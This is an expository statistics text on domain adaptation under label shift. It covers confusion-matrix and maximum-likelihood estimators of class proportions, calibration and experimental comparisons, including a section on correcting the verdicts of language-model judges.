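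In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under strong assumptions about how the populations are related, and even if a small, known class contains a perfect classifier for the target. But they also found settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect. The number of labelled source examples then depends only on the flexibility of the class, as in ordinary learning. Unlabelled target data can therefore provably help in these settings, although they do not improve the worst-case rate in the setting of Kpotufe and Martinet.

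Smoothness excludes the alternating labels more directly. If p(y|x) can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, inputs 0.001 apart can differ by at most 0.01 in their probability of class 1. This smoothness assumption lets nearest neighbours succeed without weights. It is often reasonable when the input is a blood test result or a person's age. For images, whether it is reasonable depends on the measure of distance, since a small change in the pixels can be medically important.

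Another reply is that worst-case theorems overemphasise tasks that rarely occur. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2026) assign a probability to every combination of source inputs, target inputs and true classifier, and measure a method by its average target error. They characterise the best method for any such assignment and prove a lower bound on every method's error, based on how uncertain the target labels remain given the data.

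If the two indistinguishable tasks are equally likely, no method can average less than 50% error. If experience suggests that the first occurs 95% of the time, predicting class 1 gives an average error of 5%. The data are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the assumed probabilities, and if those are wrong, the expected error will be wrong too.

### When the source covers only part of the target

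In practice, overlap often fails for a recognisable group, such as the patients over 80 in the earlier example, who made up 30% of the target but none of the source. Fang, Lu and colleagues show in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that weighting then minimises the wrong quantity. The weighted source loss includes only the part of the target that the source covers, so it is never higher than the true target loss. If a classifier has a 5% error rate among the younger patients, the weighted estimate is 0.7 × 5% = 3.5%. The true error could be between 3.5% and 33.5%, depending on the error rate among patients over 80.

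Fang and colleagues illustrate the risk with four squares in a two-by-two grid. The source contains only the two squares on the left, with one class in the top square and the other in the bottom one. The target contains all four. If the squares on the right have the same classes as the squares beside them, a weighted classifier extends its boundary to the right and performs well. If the classes on the right are reversed, the same classifier is correct only half the time, no better than guessing.

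Their solution requires some labelled target examples, which they divide into two groups by learning the outline of the source data and checking which examples fall inside it. They use the examples inside to estimate the weights for the source data, and add those outside directly to the training set. The two parts of the loss are weighted by their shares of the target. In the grid experiment, 200 source examples and four labelled target examples, one per square, were enough to learn the reversed pattern. That was an unusually easy case, because one example was enough to identify a square's class. In real data, a missing group may need many more labels, and the method can also put target examples on the wrong side of the outline.

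Without target labels, the options are to have a person decide cases from the missing group or to let the model extrapolate. For the patients over 80, extrapolating means assuming that a relation learned from younger people still holds at ages missing from the source data, an assumption that cannot be tested with the available data.

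## Estimating class proportions from a classifier's confusion matrix

Correcting for label shift requires an estimate of q(y), the class proportions in the target, from unlabelled inputs. One can count how often a classifier predicts each class on these inputs, but the counts need correcting because the classifier makes mistakes. Under label shift, its error rates within each class are the same on the source and the target, so one can measure them on the source and use them to correct the target counts.

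### Why the error rates carry over

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of ill patients (its true positive rate, or TPR) and 10% of healthy ones (its false positive rate, or FPR) in the source. Under label shift, each group has the same distribution of the input x in the target as in the source. Since the classifier's prediction depends only on x, it also flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in the target. Lipton and colleagues prove this for any number of classes: if ŷ is the prediction of a fixed classifier, then q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, biased or uncalibrated.

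Other measures of the classifier's performance do change. When 10% of patients are ill, 47% of those it flags are ill, and it classifies about 89% of all patients correctly. When half are ill, 89% of those it flags are ill, and it classifies 85% of all patients correctly.

The error rates must come from source examples that the classifier did not train on, because classifiers usually make fewer mistakes on their training data. Lipton and colleagues train the classifier on half of the source examples and measure the error rates on the other half. They suggest that using all the examples for both steps may work better in large samples, though this would introduce a small bias that they could not quantify. A hospital that already has a classifier trained on older data does not need to split its examples.

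### The correction for two classes

Let π be the share of ill patients in the target and r the share that the classifier flags. The flagged patients are the ill ones it catches and the healthy ones it flags by mistake:

r = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

Solving for π gives

π = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the classifier flags 24% of target patients, the estimated share who are ill is (24 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 20%. This is consistent with the 24% flagged, because the classifier flags 80% of the ill patients (16% of all patients) and 10% of the healthy ones (8% of all patients). The raw count of 24% is too high because false alarms (8% of patients) outnumber missed cases (4%). With these error rates, the raw count is too high when less than a third of patients are ill and too low when more than a third are. The cough example used the same formula, with the cough as the classifier.

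Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In machine learning, George Forman proposed it in 2008 as the adjusted count. *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching* (Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2023) describes two research communities that seem to have worked on the problem independently. One, called quantification, wanted the class proportions themselves, and the other wanted weights for correcting a classifier.

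The formula fails if the error rates change. Suppose a new strain of the disease is harder to see on X-rays, so the true positive rate falls to 60% without anyone noticing. If 20% of patients are ill, the classifier flags 12% + 8% = 20% of patients, and the formula gives (20 − 10)/70 = 14%. As in the cough example, the mistake cannot be detected from the count alone.

For rare diseases, a change in the false positive rate causes a larger error. If 1% of patients are ill and the false positive rate rises from 10% to 12%, the classifier flags 12.7% of patients and the estimate is 3.8%, almost four times the true share.

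### Many classes

With k classes, each predicted class gives one equation:

q(ŷ=i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ=i | y=j) q(y=j)

The left-hand side is the share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to class i. The probabilities on the right come from the confusion matrix measured on the source data. This leaves k equations for the k unknown proportions q(y=j). The table gives an invented example with three classes.

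| Prediction | Healthy patients | Patients with a cold | Patients with pneumonia | All target patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 80% | 20% | 10% | 27% |
| Cold | 10% | 60% | 30% | 35% |
| Pneumonia | 10% | 20% | 60% | 38% |

The only proportions that fit the last column are 20% healthy, 30% with a cold and 50% with pneumonia. The estimate for pneumonia from the raw count would have been 38%.

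Lipton and colleagues call their version Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It solves for the class weights directly. Let C be the matrix of joint frequencies p(ŷ=i, y=j) in the source, and μ the list of prediction frequencies in the target. Then

μ = C w, so ŵ = Ĉ⁻¹ μ̂

where the hats mark estimates from data. If the source in the example contains 50% healthy patients, 30% with a cold and 20% with pneumonia, the weights are 0.4, 1 and 2.5.

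The confusion matrix can be inverted only if no class's column is a weighted combination of the others. With two classes, the true and false positive rates must differ. A classifier that gives every input the same label fails this condition.

### How weak classifiers magnify errors

Even an invertible confusion matrix can give very imprecise estimates. The two-class formula divides any error in the observed rate by TPR − FPR. An error of 2 percentage points becomes 2.9 points if the TPR is 80% and the FPR is 10%, but 20 points if they are 55% and 45%. With about 625 target patients, an observed rate near 50% has a standard error of 2 points. Estimating the corrected share that precisely with the second classifier would take 62,500 patients, even if its error rates were known exactly.

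In practice, the error rates are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an approximate variance formula that includes this uncertainty:

variance = [ r(1−r)/m + (1−π)² FPR(1−FPR)/n₀ + π² TPR(1−TPR)/n₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here m is the number of target patients, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of healthy and ill source patients used to measure the error rates. In the 24% example, with 1,000 target patients, 900 healthy source patients and 100 ill ones, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Unlimited target data would reduce it only to 1.6 points, because the error rates would still be uncertain.

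For many classes, Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · [ ‖w‖² log(n)/n + k log(m)/m ]

where n is the number of source examples behind the confusion matrix, c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of C. This is the smallest factor by which C can shrink a vector. If σ is close to zero, two very different sets of weights can produce almost the same predictions, so a small sampling error in the predictions can cause a large error in the weights.

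Calculating σ requires only source data, and Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier with the largest σ. For a perfect classifier, σ is the share of the rarest class in the source, so they recommend collecting equal numbers of examples from each class when nothing is known about the target.

The guarantee requires n to exceed 80 log(n)/σ². With ten equally common classes and a perfect classifier, that is about 91,000 examples, more than MNIST contains. The method often works with far fewer examples, even though the guarantee no longer applies.

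Dussap and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the error in the estimated proportions for a version of the method that does not allow negative estimates. With two classes, the bound divides the sampling error by TPR − FPR, as the simple formula does. It improves most on the earlier bound when one class is rare in both populations. If 1% of source patients are ill, the earlier bound multiplies part of the error by 99 even for a perfect classifier, and the new one has no such factor.

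*Minimax optimal approaches to the label shift problem in non-parametric settings* (2020) compares how hard it is to estimate the proportions and to learn the classifier. It proves a lower bound on the excess error of any method whose target data are all unlabelled, and shows that the matching approach of Lipton and colleagues attains it. When the inputs have more dimensions, the bound shrinks more slowly with the number of source examples, but its dependence on the number of target inputs stays the same. This is a large advantage over estimating input weights.

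### Missing classes, negative estimates and soft predictions

A class missing from the source has no column in the confusion matrix, so the method cannot estimate its share. Its members also distort the other estimates. Suppose 10% of target patients have a new infection and the classifier flags half of them as having the old disease. If 20% of the remaining patients have the old disease, the classifier flags 26.6% of everyone, and the formula gives 23.7% as the old disease's share of all patients, compared with a true share of 18%.

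A class may also be so rare in the source that the classifier never predicts it. The matrix then has a row of zeros and no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes with others or replacing hard predictions with predicted probabilities. For example, a classifier might assign an average illness probability of 30% to ill patients and 5% to healthy ones, but never more than 50% to anyone. Its hard predictions can't be used to estimate the share of ill patients, because it labels everyone healthy. But if its average output for target patients is 10%, the estimated share is (10 − 5)/(30 − 5) = 20%. The probabilities need not be calibrated, because the formula corrects the averages.

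Hard predictions discard information even when the matrix is invertible, since a patient with a 51% chance of illness counts the same as one with a 99% chance. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argues that this kind of loss makes BBSE less precise than maximum likelihood.

The estimated proportion of a class can be negative. For example, if the classifier flags 8% of target patients and its false positive rate is 10%, the formula gives −2.9%. Negative estimates are common for rare classes. If nobody in the target is ill, sampling error alone makes the estimate negative about half the time. For retraining, Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, because a negative weight would reward the classifier for mistakes. Dussap and colleagues instead choose the best-fitting non-negative proportions, and report slightly better results.

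Negative estimates are worth recording before they are removed. A share of −3% may be noise, but a share of −15% estimated from thousands of patients refutes label shift, as the share of 250% did in the earlier example.

### Shrinking uncertain weights

To guard against unstable estimates, Lipton and colleagues leave all weights at 1, which means no correction, if σ is below a chosen threshold. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) replaces this all-or-nothing rule with a two-step method called RLLS.

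They write each weight as 1 + θ, so that θ = 0 means no shift. The first step chooses θ to minimise

‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖

where b̂ is the difference between the prediction frequencies in the target and the source. The first term measures how well the weights explain this difference. The second penalises large shifts, with a factor Δ that reflects the uncertainty in the confusion matrix. The second step sets ŵ = 1 + λθ̂, with λ between 0 and 1. In the cough example, the full class weights are 5 and 0.56. With λ = ½ they become 3 and 0.78, as if 30% of target patients were ill instead of 50%.

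Like flattening input weights, this shrinkage trades some bias for stability. The error bound for RLLS does not require a minimum number of source examples. The theory also suggests when to trust the weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, λ should be 1 if the number of target inputs is at least

1 / [θ_max² (σ − 1/√n)²]

and 0 otherwise, where θ_max is the largest shift the user expects. With n = 1,000 and θ_max = 1, the threshold is about 210 target inputs for σ = 0.1, but about 3,000 for σ = 0.05.

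### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE in 2018 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, they kept the classes equally common in the source data and drew random class proportions for the target. As the amount of data grew, the error in BBSE's weights fell faster than the error in those from a kernel matching method, which could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. BBSE did worse when the dataset was extremely small, because it had to set aside half the data to measure the confusion matrix. CIFAR-10 was too large for the kernel method, so they compared the corrected classifier only with an unweighted one on that dataset.

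Azizzadenesheli and colleagues compared RLLS with BBSE on the same two collections. With 10,000 source and 10,000 target images from CIFAR-10, RLLS estimated the weights more accurately than BBSE when the shift was large, in some cases with an error ten times smaller. Accuracy alone was a misleading measure of the resulting classifiers, because when one class dominates the target, a classifier can score well by always predicting it. On a score that counts all classes equally, BBSE and unweighted training did poorly under the largest shifts, and RLLS did much better.

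Another test used 1,000 MNIST images as the source and made five of the ten digits rare. Unweighted training gave the best classifier with fewer than about 10 target images, partial weights with between 10 and 500, and full weights with more than 1,000. When the initial classifier was worse, more target images were needed before full weights worked best.

In these experiments, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that a penalty about a hundredth of its theoretical size worked better, which makes the guarantee about a hundred times weaker. A more important limitation is that both groups created their shifts by drawing images at random within each class, so label shift held by design, and the results show how well the methods estimate weights when that assumption is true. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues warn that real data usually violate the assumption, and that unweighted training sometimes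 beat both methods even in their simulations.

### Contaminated target data

Dussap and colleagues studied what happens when the target data contain inputs from an unknown class. BBSE describes each group of inputs by how often the classifier predicts each class, and these frequencies always add up to one. Any unknown group therefore looks like some combination of the known classes, at least if negative shares are allowed, so the frequencies can't be used to identify it as unknown.

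Kernel features can do better because, with a Gaussian kernel, inputs far from all the known classes have features that hardly overlap with those of the known classes. A method that matches average features and lets the known proportions sum to less than one can then avoid counting such inputs toward any known class.

In simulations with five known classes, Dussap and colleagues let unknown inputs make up as much as 30% of the target. The Gaussian kernel method was clearly the most accurate when these inputs were spread widely or lay far from the known classes, but it lost this advantage when they lay among the known classes. The researchers also used blood cell measurements from seven laboratories, with the cells sorted into ten types by experts. They removed one type at a time from the source but left it in the target. The Gaussian kernel method again performed best, especially when the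 missing type was common. Source and target always came from the same laboratory because measurements varied too much between laboratories for the label shift assumption to be reasonable.

However, contamination has a limited effect on the simple two-class formula. If a share ε of the target is foreign, it can change the observed rate by at most ε, and the estimate by at most ε/(TPR − FPR). A weak classifier therefore magnifies contamination, as it does sampling error. With rates of 80% and 10%, 1% contamination moves the estimate by at most about 1.4 percentage points.

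Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves a guarantee for maximum likelihood that holds for contamination of any kind. If the classifier's source posteriors are correct, the squared error in the proportions is at most a constant times

ε + k log(n/k)/n

plus a small term for the chosen confidence level, where n is now the number of target inputs. With ten classes and 10,000 target inputs, the second term is about 0.007, so contamination well below 0.7% hardly changes the guarantee. The constant depends on how distinct the classes are and can be large when they are similar.

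### Correcting the verdicts of language-model judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge is a classifier with the classes "correct" and "incorrect", and the share of answers it accepts is an uncorrected estimate of the share that are correct. Lee and colleagues correct this estimate with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The human-graded answers are the source data, which supply the judge's error rates, and the ungraded answers are the target data.

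One test of the correction used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers, and its error rates were estimated from human votes on a tenth of the pairs. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias in the estimated win rates of all six models tested. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

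Lee and colleagues show that if an LLM judge is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers, it must be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected estimate of the share of correct answers can be more precise than the average of the same number of human grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, so the human votes would have been more informative on their own, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The correction is more useful when the existing human grades are for a set of answers with a different share of correct ones. In simulations of this case, the corrected estimate remained unbiased, while the average of the old human grades was biased.

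A judge's error rates may also depend on which model wrote the answer, which violates the label shift assumption. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The gap between the judge's true and false positive rates was 38 points on Qwen's answers but only 9 on Gemma's. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

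The frequency of a rare event is hard to estimate even when the error rates are stable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point, and applied the formula to 65,704 pairs. The false positive rate was estimated from 3 mistakes on 94 pairs, so its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of some group of pairs similar, all of those pairs could be false positives.

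A count of zero is even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault in conversations with AI agents and flagged nothing in one batch. Suppose a judge catches 20% of faulty conversations and raises no false alarms. If 10% of conversations are faulty, it will flag none in a random sample of 100 about 13% of the time, and the formula will then estimate the fault rate as zero.

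## Estimating class proportions by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood chooses the class proportions that make the observed target inputs most probable. It uses the classifier's predicted probabilities, which include information about confidence that counting predicted classes discards. It often gives more precise estimates than a confusion matrix, but it requires a classifier that is well calibrated on the source data.

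### A likelihood without a model of the inputs

Under label shift, the target inputs are a mixture of the source's class distributions. The log-likelihood of m target inputs x′ⱼ is therefore

Σⱼ log q(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ log Σₖ q(k) p(x′ⱼ|k)

where k runs over the classes. Computing this directly would require a model of p(x|k), and a model of what all pneumonia X-rays look like is much harder to build than a classifier. Bayes' rule removes the need for one. Substituting p(x|k) = p(k|x) p(x) / p(k) gives

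Σⱼ log p(x′ⱼ) + Σⱼ log Σₖ w(k) p(k|x′ⱼ), with w(k) = q(k) / p(k)

The first sum does not depend on the target's class proportions, so it does not affect where the maximum is. The second sum needs only the source posteriors, which the classifier supplies, and the source's class proportions.

The expression inside the second logarithm is the input weight q(x)/p(x) that the class weights imply. Maximum likelihood therefore has the same objective as KLIEP, the method for estimating input weights, with the source posteriors in place of the Gaussian kernels. KLIEP has to learn how the weight varies with x, whereas the label shift assumption leaves only one number per class to estimate.

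### The two alternating steps

No formula gives the maximum directly, so Saerens and colleagues found it with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for problems with missing data. The missing data here are the target labels. The procedure starts with the source proportions as its estimate q̂(y) and repeats two steps:

1. Adjust each target input's posteriors to the current estimate by multiplying them by the class weights q̂(y) / p(y) and rescaling.
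2. Average the adjusted posteriors over all target inputs. The averages are the new q̂(y).

The first step of each round fills in every missing label with class probabilities, and the second calculates the class proportions by treating those probabilities as fractional counts of real labels. No round can lower the likelihood. The computation per round grows with the number of target inputs times the number of classes and does not depend on image size.

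In the cough example, 10% of source patients are ill, and half of the target patients cough. The steps give:

| Round | Ill, among those who cough | Ill, among those who do not cough | New estimate of the share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 2.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 4.8% | 24.7% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 7.6% | 32.1% |
| 4 | 65.5% | 10.6% | 38.0% |
| 5 | 71.0% | 13.3% | 42.2% |
| 10 | 79.1% | 19.2% | 49.1% |
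| Limit | 80% | 20% | 50% |

In round 1 all the weights are 1, so the result is the average of the source posteriors over the target patients, which is the covariate-shift estimate of 16.7%. From round 2 onwards, the weights account for label shift. If more patients are ill than the source suggested, a patient with a cough is more likely to be ill than in the source, which raises the estimate again. The process stops when the estimated share matches the average of the posteriors it produces.

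In this example, each round near the maximum removes 36% of the remaining gap. Progress is much slower when the inputs are only weakly related to the class. If 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones coughed, each round near a share of 50% would remove only 1% of the gap. A rule that stops once the estimate changes by less than 0.1 percentage points could then stop about 10 points from the maximum.

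### One maximum, and when it is unique

The log-likelihood is a concave function of the class proportions, meaning that it curves downwards or is flat. This is because, for each target input, the expression inside the logarithm is linear in the class proportions. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, and so is a sum of such logarithms. Any local maximum over the possible class proportions is therefore also a global one, which rules out the problem Saerens and colleagues warned of in 2002, that the procedure might get stuck at a merely local maximum. Concavity also means that any standard convex optimiser can replace the two steps. Saerens and Decaestecker credit the result to du Plessis and Sugiyama (2014) and to Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*.

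The starting point still matters because a class whose estimated share is zero has zero weight in every later round, so its share can never rise. Starting from the source proportions avoids this, as long as every class occurs in the source.

A concave function can also have a flat top, where many answers are equally good. Suppose that 20% of healthy patients, 50% of patients with bronchitis and 80% of patients with pneumonia cough, and that coughing is the only input. If half the target patients cough, the whole target group could have bronchitis, or half could have pneumonia while the rest are healthy. Both explanations have the same likelihood, as does any mixture of the two. With unlimited data, the maximum is unique if no class's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others. With two classes, this only requires that their distributions differ.

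Garg and colleagues proved that, for a calibrated classifier, the corresponding condition on its outputs holds exactly when the confusion matrix of average predicted probabilities is invertible. Maximum likelihood therefore cannot recover class proportions that this matrix leaves undetermined.

Maximum likelihood never produces a negative share, unlike the confusion-matrix formula. If only 15% of target patients cough, the formula gives −8% ill and maximum likelihood gives 0%. This can hide a failed assumption. In the earlier example where the formula gave a share of 250%, maximum likelihood would give 100%, which looks possible. An estimate of 0% or 100% is a reason to check whether the fitted mixture reproduces the target inputs.

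### What both methods get right with unlimited data

Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, proposed Fisher consistency as a minimum requirement for estimators of class proportions. An estimator is Fisher consistent if it gives exactly the true class proportions when applied to the whole population. Under label shift with two classes, the confusion-matrix formula and the EM procedure both meet this requirement. CDE-Iterate, a 2009 method that repeatedly readjusts a classifier and counts its predictions, does not. Fisher consistency does not measure the size of the error in a finite sample, so Tasche uses it only to rule methods out.

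Maximum likelihood also works under a slightly weaker assumption, which Tasche calls an invariant density ratio. The frequencies of inputs within each class may change, as long as the ratio of each input's frequency among ill patients to its frequency among healthy ones stays the same. For example, suppose a test is positive in 64% of ill patients and 16% of healthy ones, negative in 16% and 64%, and inconclusive in 20% of both. A bad batch of tests then raises the inconclusive share to 50% in both groups. If positive results fall to 40% and 10%, and negative results to 10% and 40%, all three ratios are unchanged.

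If 20% of the target patients are ill, 16% of all patients now test positive. A classifier that flags only positive tests has a true positive rate of 64% and a false positive rate of 16% in the source, so the confusion-matrix formula gives an estimate of 0% ill. Maximum likelihood still gives 20%, because a positive test is as strong evidence of illness as before and an inconclusive one still carries no information.

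### Testing whether the proportions changed

Saerens and colleagues also use the likelihood to test whether the class proportions have shifted. They compare the log-likelihood at its maximum with its value at the source proportions. If the proportions have not changed, twice the difference approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of classes.

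In the cough example, the difference is 0.131 per target patient. With 20 patients, of whom ten cough, the test statistic is 2 × 20 × 0.131 = 5.2, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84. But the test assumes label shift, so like the earlier test on a classifier's predictions, it cannot identify the type of shift. Saerens and colleagues lost a little accuracy when they adjusted unnecessarily, and they also recommend adjusting only after a significant result.

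### Why calibration matters

Maximum likelihood estimation uses the classifier's predicted probabilities as if they were correct, so errors in them carry over into the estimated class proportions. Estimating the proportions with a confusion matrix corrects for the classifier's measured errors.

Suppose a classifier's predicted odds of illness in the cough example are twice the true odds. Its probabilities are then 47.1% for patients who cough and 5.3% for those who don't, instead of 30.8% and 2.7%. If the target is identical to the source, 10% of its patients are ill, but the EM procedure converges to 41.4% even though it is given the correct source share of 10%. The inflated probabilities raise the estimated share of ill patients, and each round uses that estimate to raise the probabilities again. If half the target patients cough, the procedure converges to 92.9%, while the correct answer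 under label shift is 50%.

Overconfidence causes a different error. Garg and colleagues analyse a classifier for two classes that are equally common in the source data, where every prediction has the same confidence. Suppose the classifier is right 84% of the time in each class but states 95% confidence. If one class makes up 80% of the target data, maximum likelihood estimates its share as 72.7%. The error is proportional to the size of the shift and to the gap between accuracy and confidence, so it disappears if the target classes are equally common or the confidence is correct.

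Garg and colleagues proved, however, that a calibrated classifier is enough if the uniqueness condition also holds, even if its outputs differ from the true posteriors p(y|x). Calibration here applies to the full list of class probabilities. Among all source inputs for which the classifier outputs, say, 60% healthy, 30% cold and 10% pneumonia, the actual class frequencies must be 60%, 30% and 10%. Calibrating each class's probability separately is not enough.

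### Bias-corrected temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a temperature T before converting them into probabilities. With two classes, T = 2 turns a probability of 99% into 91%. The chosen T is the one that makes the labels of held-out source examples most probable.

A single temperature cannot correct a tendency to overestimate a particular class. No value of T turns 47.1% and 5.3% into 30.8% and 2.7%. Alexandari and colleagues therefore added a constant for each class. If zᵢ is the raw score for class i, their bias-corrected temperature scaling gives

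probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T + bᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T + bₖ)

T and the constants bᵢ are fitted on the same held-out examples, and the network stays unchanged. In the cough example, T = 1 and a constant of −log 2 for illness halve the odds of illness and restore the correct probabilities. Vector scaling, a more flexible version, keeps the constants but replaces the shared temperature with a separate multiplier for each class.

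An earlier comparison by Guo and colleagues (2017) favoured plain temperature scaling, but it used a calibration score that checks only the most probable class. Alexandari and colleagues found that the log-likelihood of held-out source labels better predicted which calibration method would help under label shift. The two methods with class constants usually scored best on that measure.

### Which source proportions to use

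The weights also require the source proportions p(y). Saerens and colleagues counted these from the source labels, but Alexandari and colleagues recommend averaging the calibrated predictions over held-out source examples, because the first EM round returns the average prediction on the target. If the target is identical to the source, this average equals p(y) only when p(y) was calculated in the same way, and otherwise the procedure finds a shift where there is none.

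In the example with doubled odds, the average source prediction is 16.1%. If we use that value as the source share, the estimate for an unshifted target is also 16.1%. The share is still wrong, but the class weight is exactly 1, so the correction doesn't change the classifier. When half the target patients cough, the estimate is 56.5%, which is much better than 92.9%, but the weight for illness is 3.5 when it should be 5. Using the average prediction as the source share therefore reduces the error from poor calibration, but calibration is still needed.

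Alexandari and colleagues compared counting the source proportions from labels with averaging the classifier's predictions, using photographs of the retina. Healthy retinas made up 73% of the source data and 90% of the target data. With plain temperature scaling, adjusting the classifier lowered its accuracy by 92 percentage points when they used label counts and raised it by 2 points when they used averaged predictions.

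With bias-corrected scaling, both choices gave the same results. This is expected mathematically, because the best-fitting constants make the average prediction for each class equal to its frequency among the held-out examples.

### Experiments against confusion-matrix methods

Saerens and colleagues' own tests favoured maximum likelihood. They trained small neural networks on 500 simulated examples from each of two classes, then varied the class proportions in the target data. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix method estimated 18.1%. At 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, EM was closer for diabetes and breast cancer, and the confusion matrix method was closer for liver disease. But they measured the confusion matrix on the training examples, which put the older method at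 a disadvantage.

The papers that introduced BBSE and RLLS did not compare them with EM. Alexandari and colleagues did so in 2020, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic eye disease. Every method received the same held-out source examples, either to calibrate the network or to measure its confusion matrix.

The tests created label shift by drawing random class proportions, setting one class to 1% or 90% of the target data, or, for the retinal images, changing the share of healthy images. The table shows the median squared error of the estimated class weights, multiplied by 1,000, at the largest sample size in each test. The RLLS results are for the version that uses predicted probabilities.

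| Images and shift | Maximum likelihood, uncalibrated | With temperature scaling | With bias correction | RLLS, uncalibrated | RLLS with bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very uneven random proportions | 7.95 | 6.93 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| MNIST, one digit at 90% | 3.16 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 2.98 | 3.38 |
| CIFAR-100, very uneven random proportions | 1,716 | 305 | 116 | 288 | 236 |
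| Retinal images, 90% healthy | 56.7 | 52.7 | 10.4 | 23.5 | 22.5 |

Without calibration, maximum likelihood had a larger error than RLLS in every case. Calibration with bias correction reduced its error by a factor of 5 to 36, making it more accurate than RLLS each time. The same calibration improved RLLS only a little. BBSE showed a similar pattern.

Maximum likelihood's advantage over RLLS depended on a large shift. When the target proportions on CIFAR-10 were close to those of the source, the errors were almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.48. On CIFAR-100 with a mild shift and the most data, RLLS had the lower error, at 73 against 88. In one exception, maximum likelihood beat RLLS even without calibration, when the healthy share of the retinal images fell to 50%.

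EM did less well in experiments on text. *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani, 2020) applied it to the outputs of several kinds of classifier and ran it for up to 1,000 rounds. EM improved the estimated proportions and the posteriors only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. With more classes or poor calibration, it converged slowly or not at all within the limit, and often made both the proportions and the posteriors worse.

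Slow convergence or a maximum away from the true proportions can explain these failures, but local maxima cannot, because the likelihood is concave. EM can still work with many classes, as the CIFAR-100 results show, but more classes mean more probabilities to calibrate and fewer held-out examples of each class to calibrate them with. Saerens and Decaestecker also mention a later finding that EM sometimes adjusts too much, and they ask whether stopping early would help. Stopping early keeps the estimate closer to the source proportions, much as the shrinkage in RLLS does, though stopping after one round would give the covariate-shift answer.

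### One framework for both families

Garg and colleagues explained why calibrated maximum likelihood tends to win. Both families of methods replace the input x with a summary z that the classifier computes from it. Under label shift, the distribution of z within each class carries over to the target, so the correct class weights satisfy

q(z) = Σₖ w(k) p(z, y=k)

for every value of z. An estimator has to choose a summary and a way of solving these equations. BBSE uses the predicted class as z and solves the equations directly. Maximum likelihood uses the full list of predicted probabilities and picks the weights that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sides. Calibration is what makes this valid, because it means that the list of probabilities is itself the correct posterior given z.

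Garg and colleagues built a hybrid to find out which of the two choices matters. It uses the predicted class as z, like BBSE, but estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. It takes the posteriors for each predicted class from the confusion matrix, so it is calibrated by construction. On simulated data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the hybrid did about as well as BBSE, while maximum likelihood with the full probabilities had a squared error 2 to 10 times smaller, so the advantage comes from the finer summary. In the cough example, the input is itself a yes-or-no answer, so summarising it loses no information and both methods give 50%.

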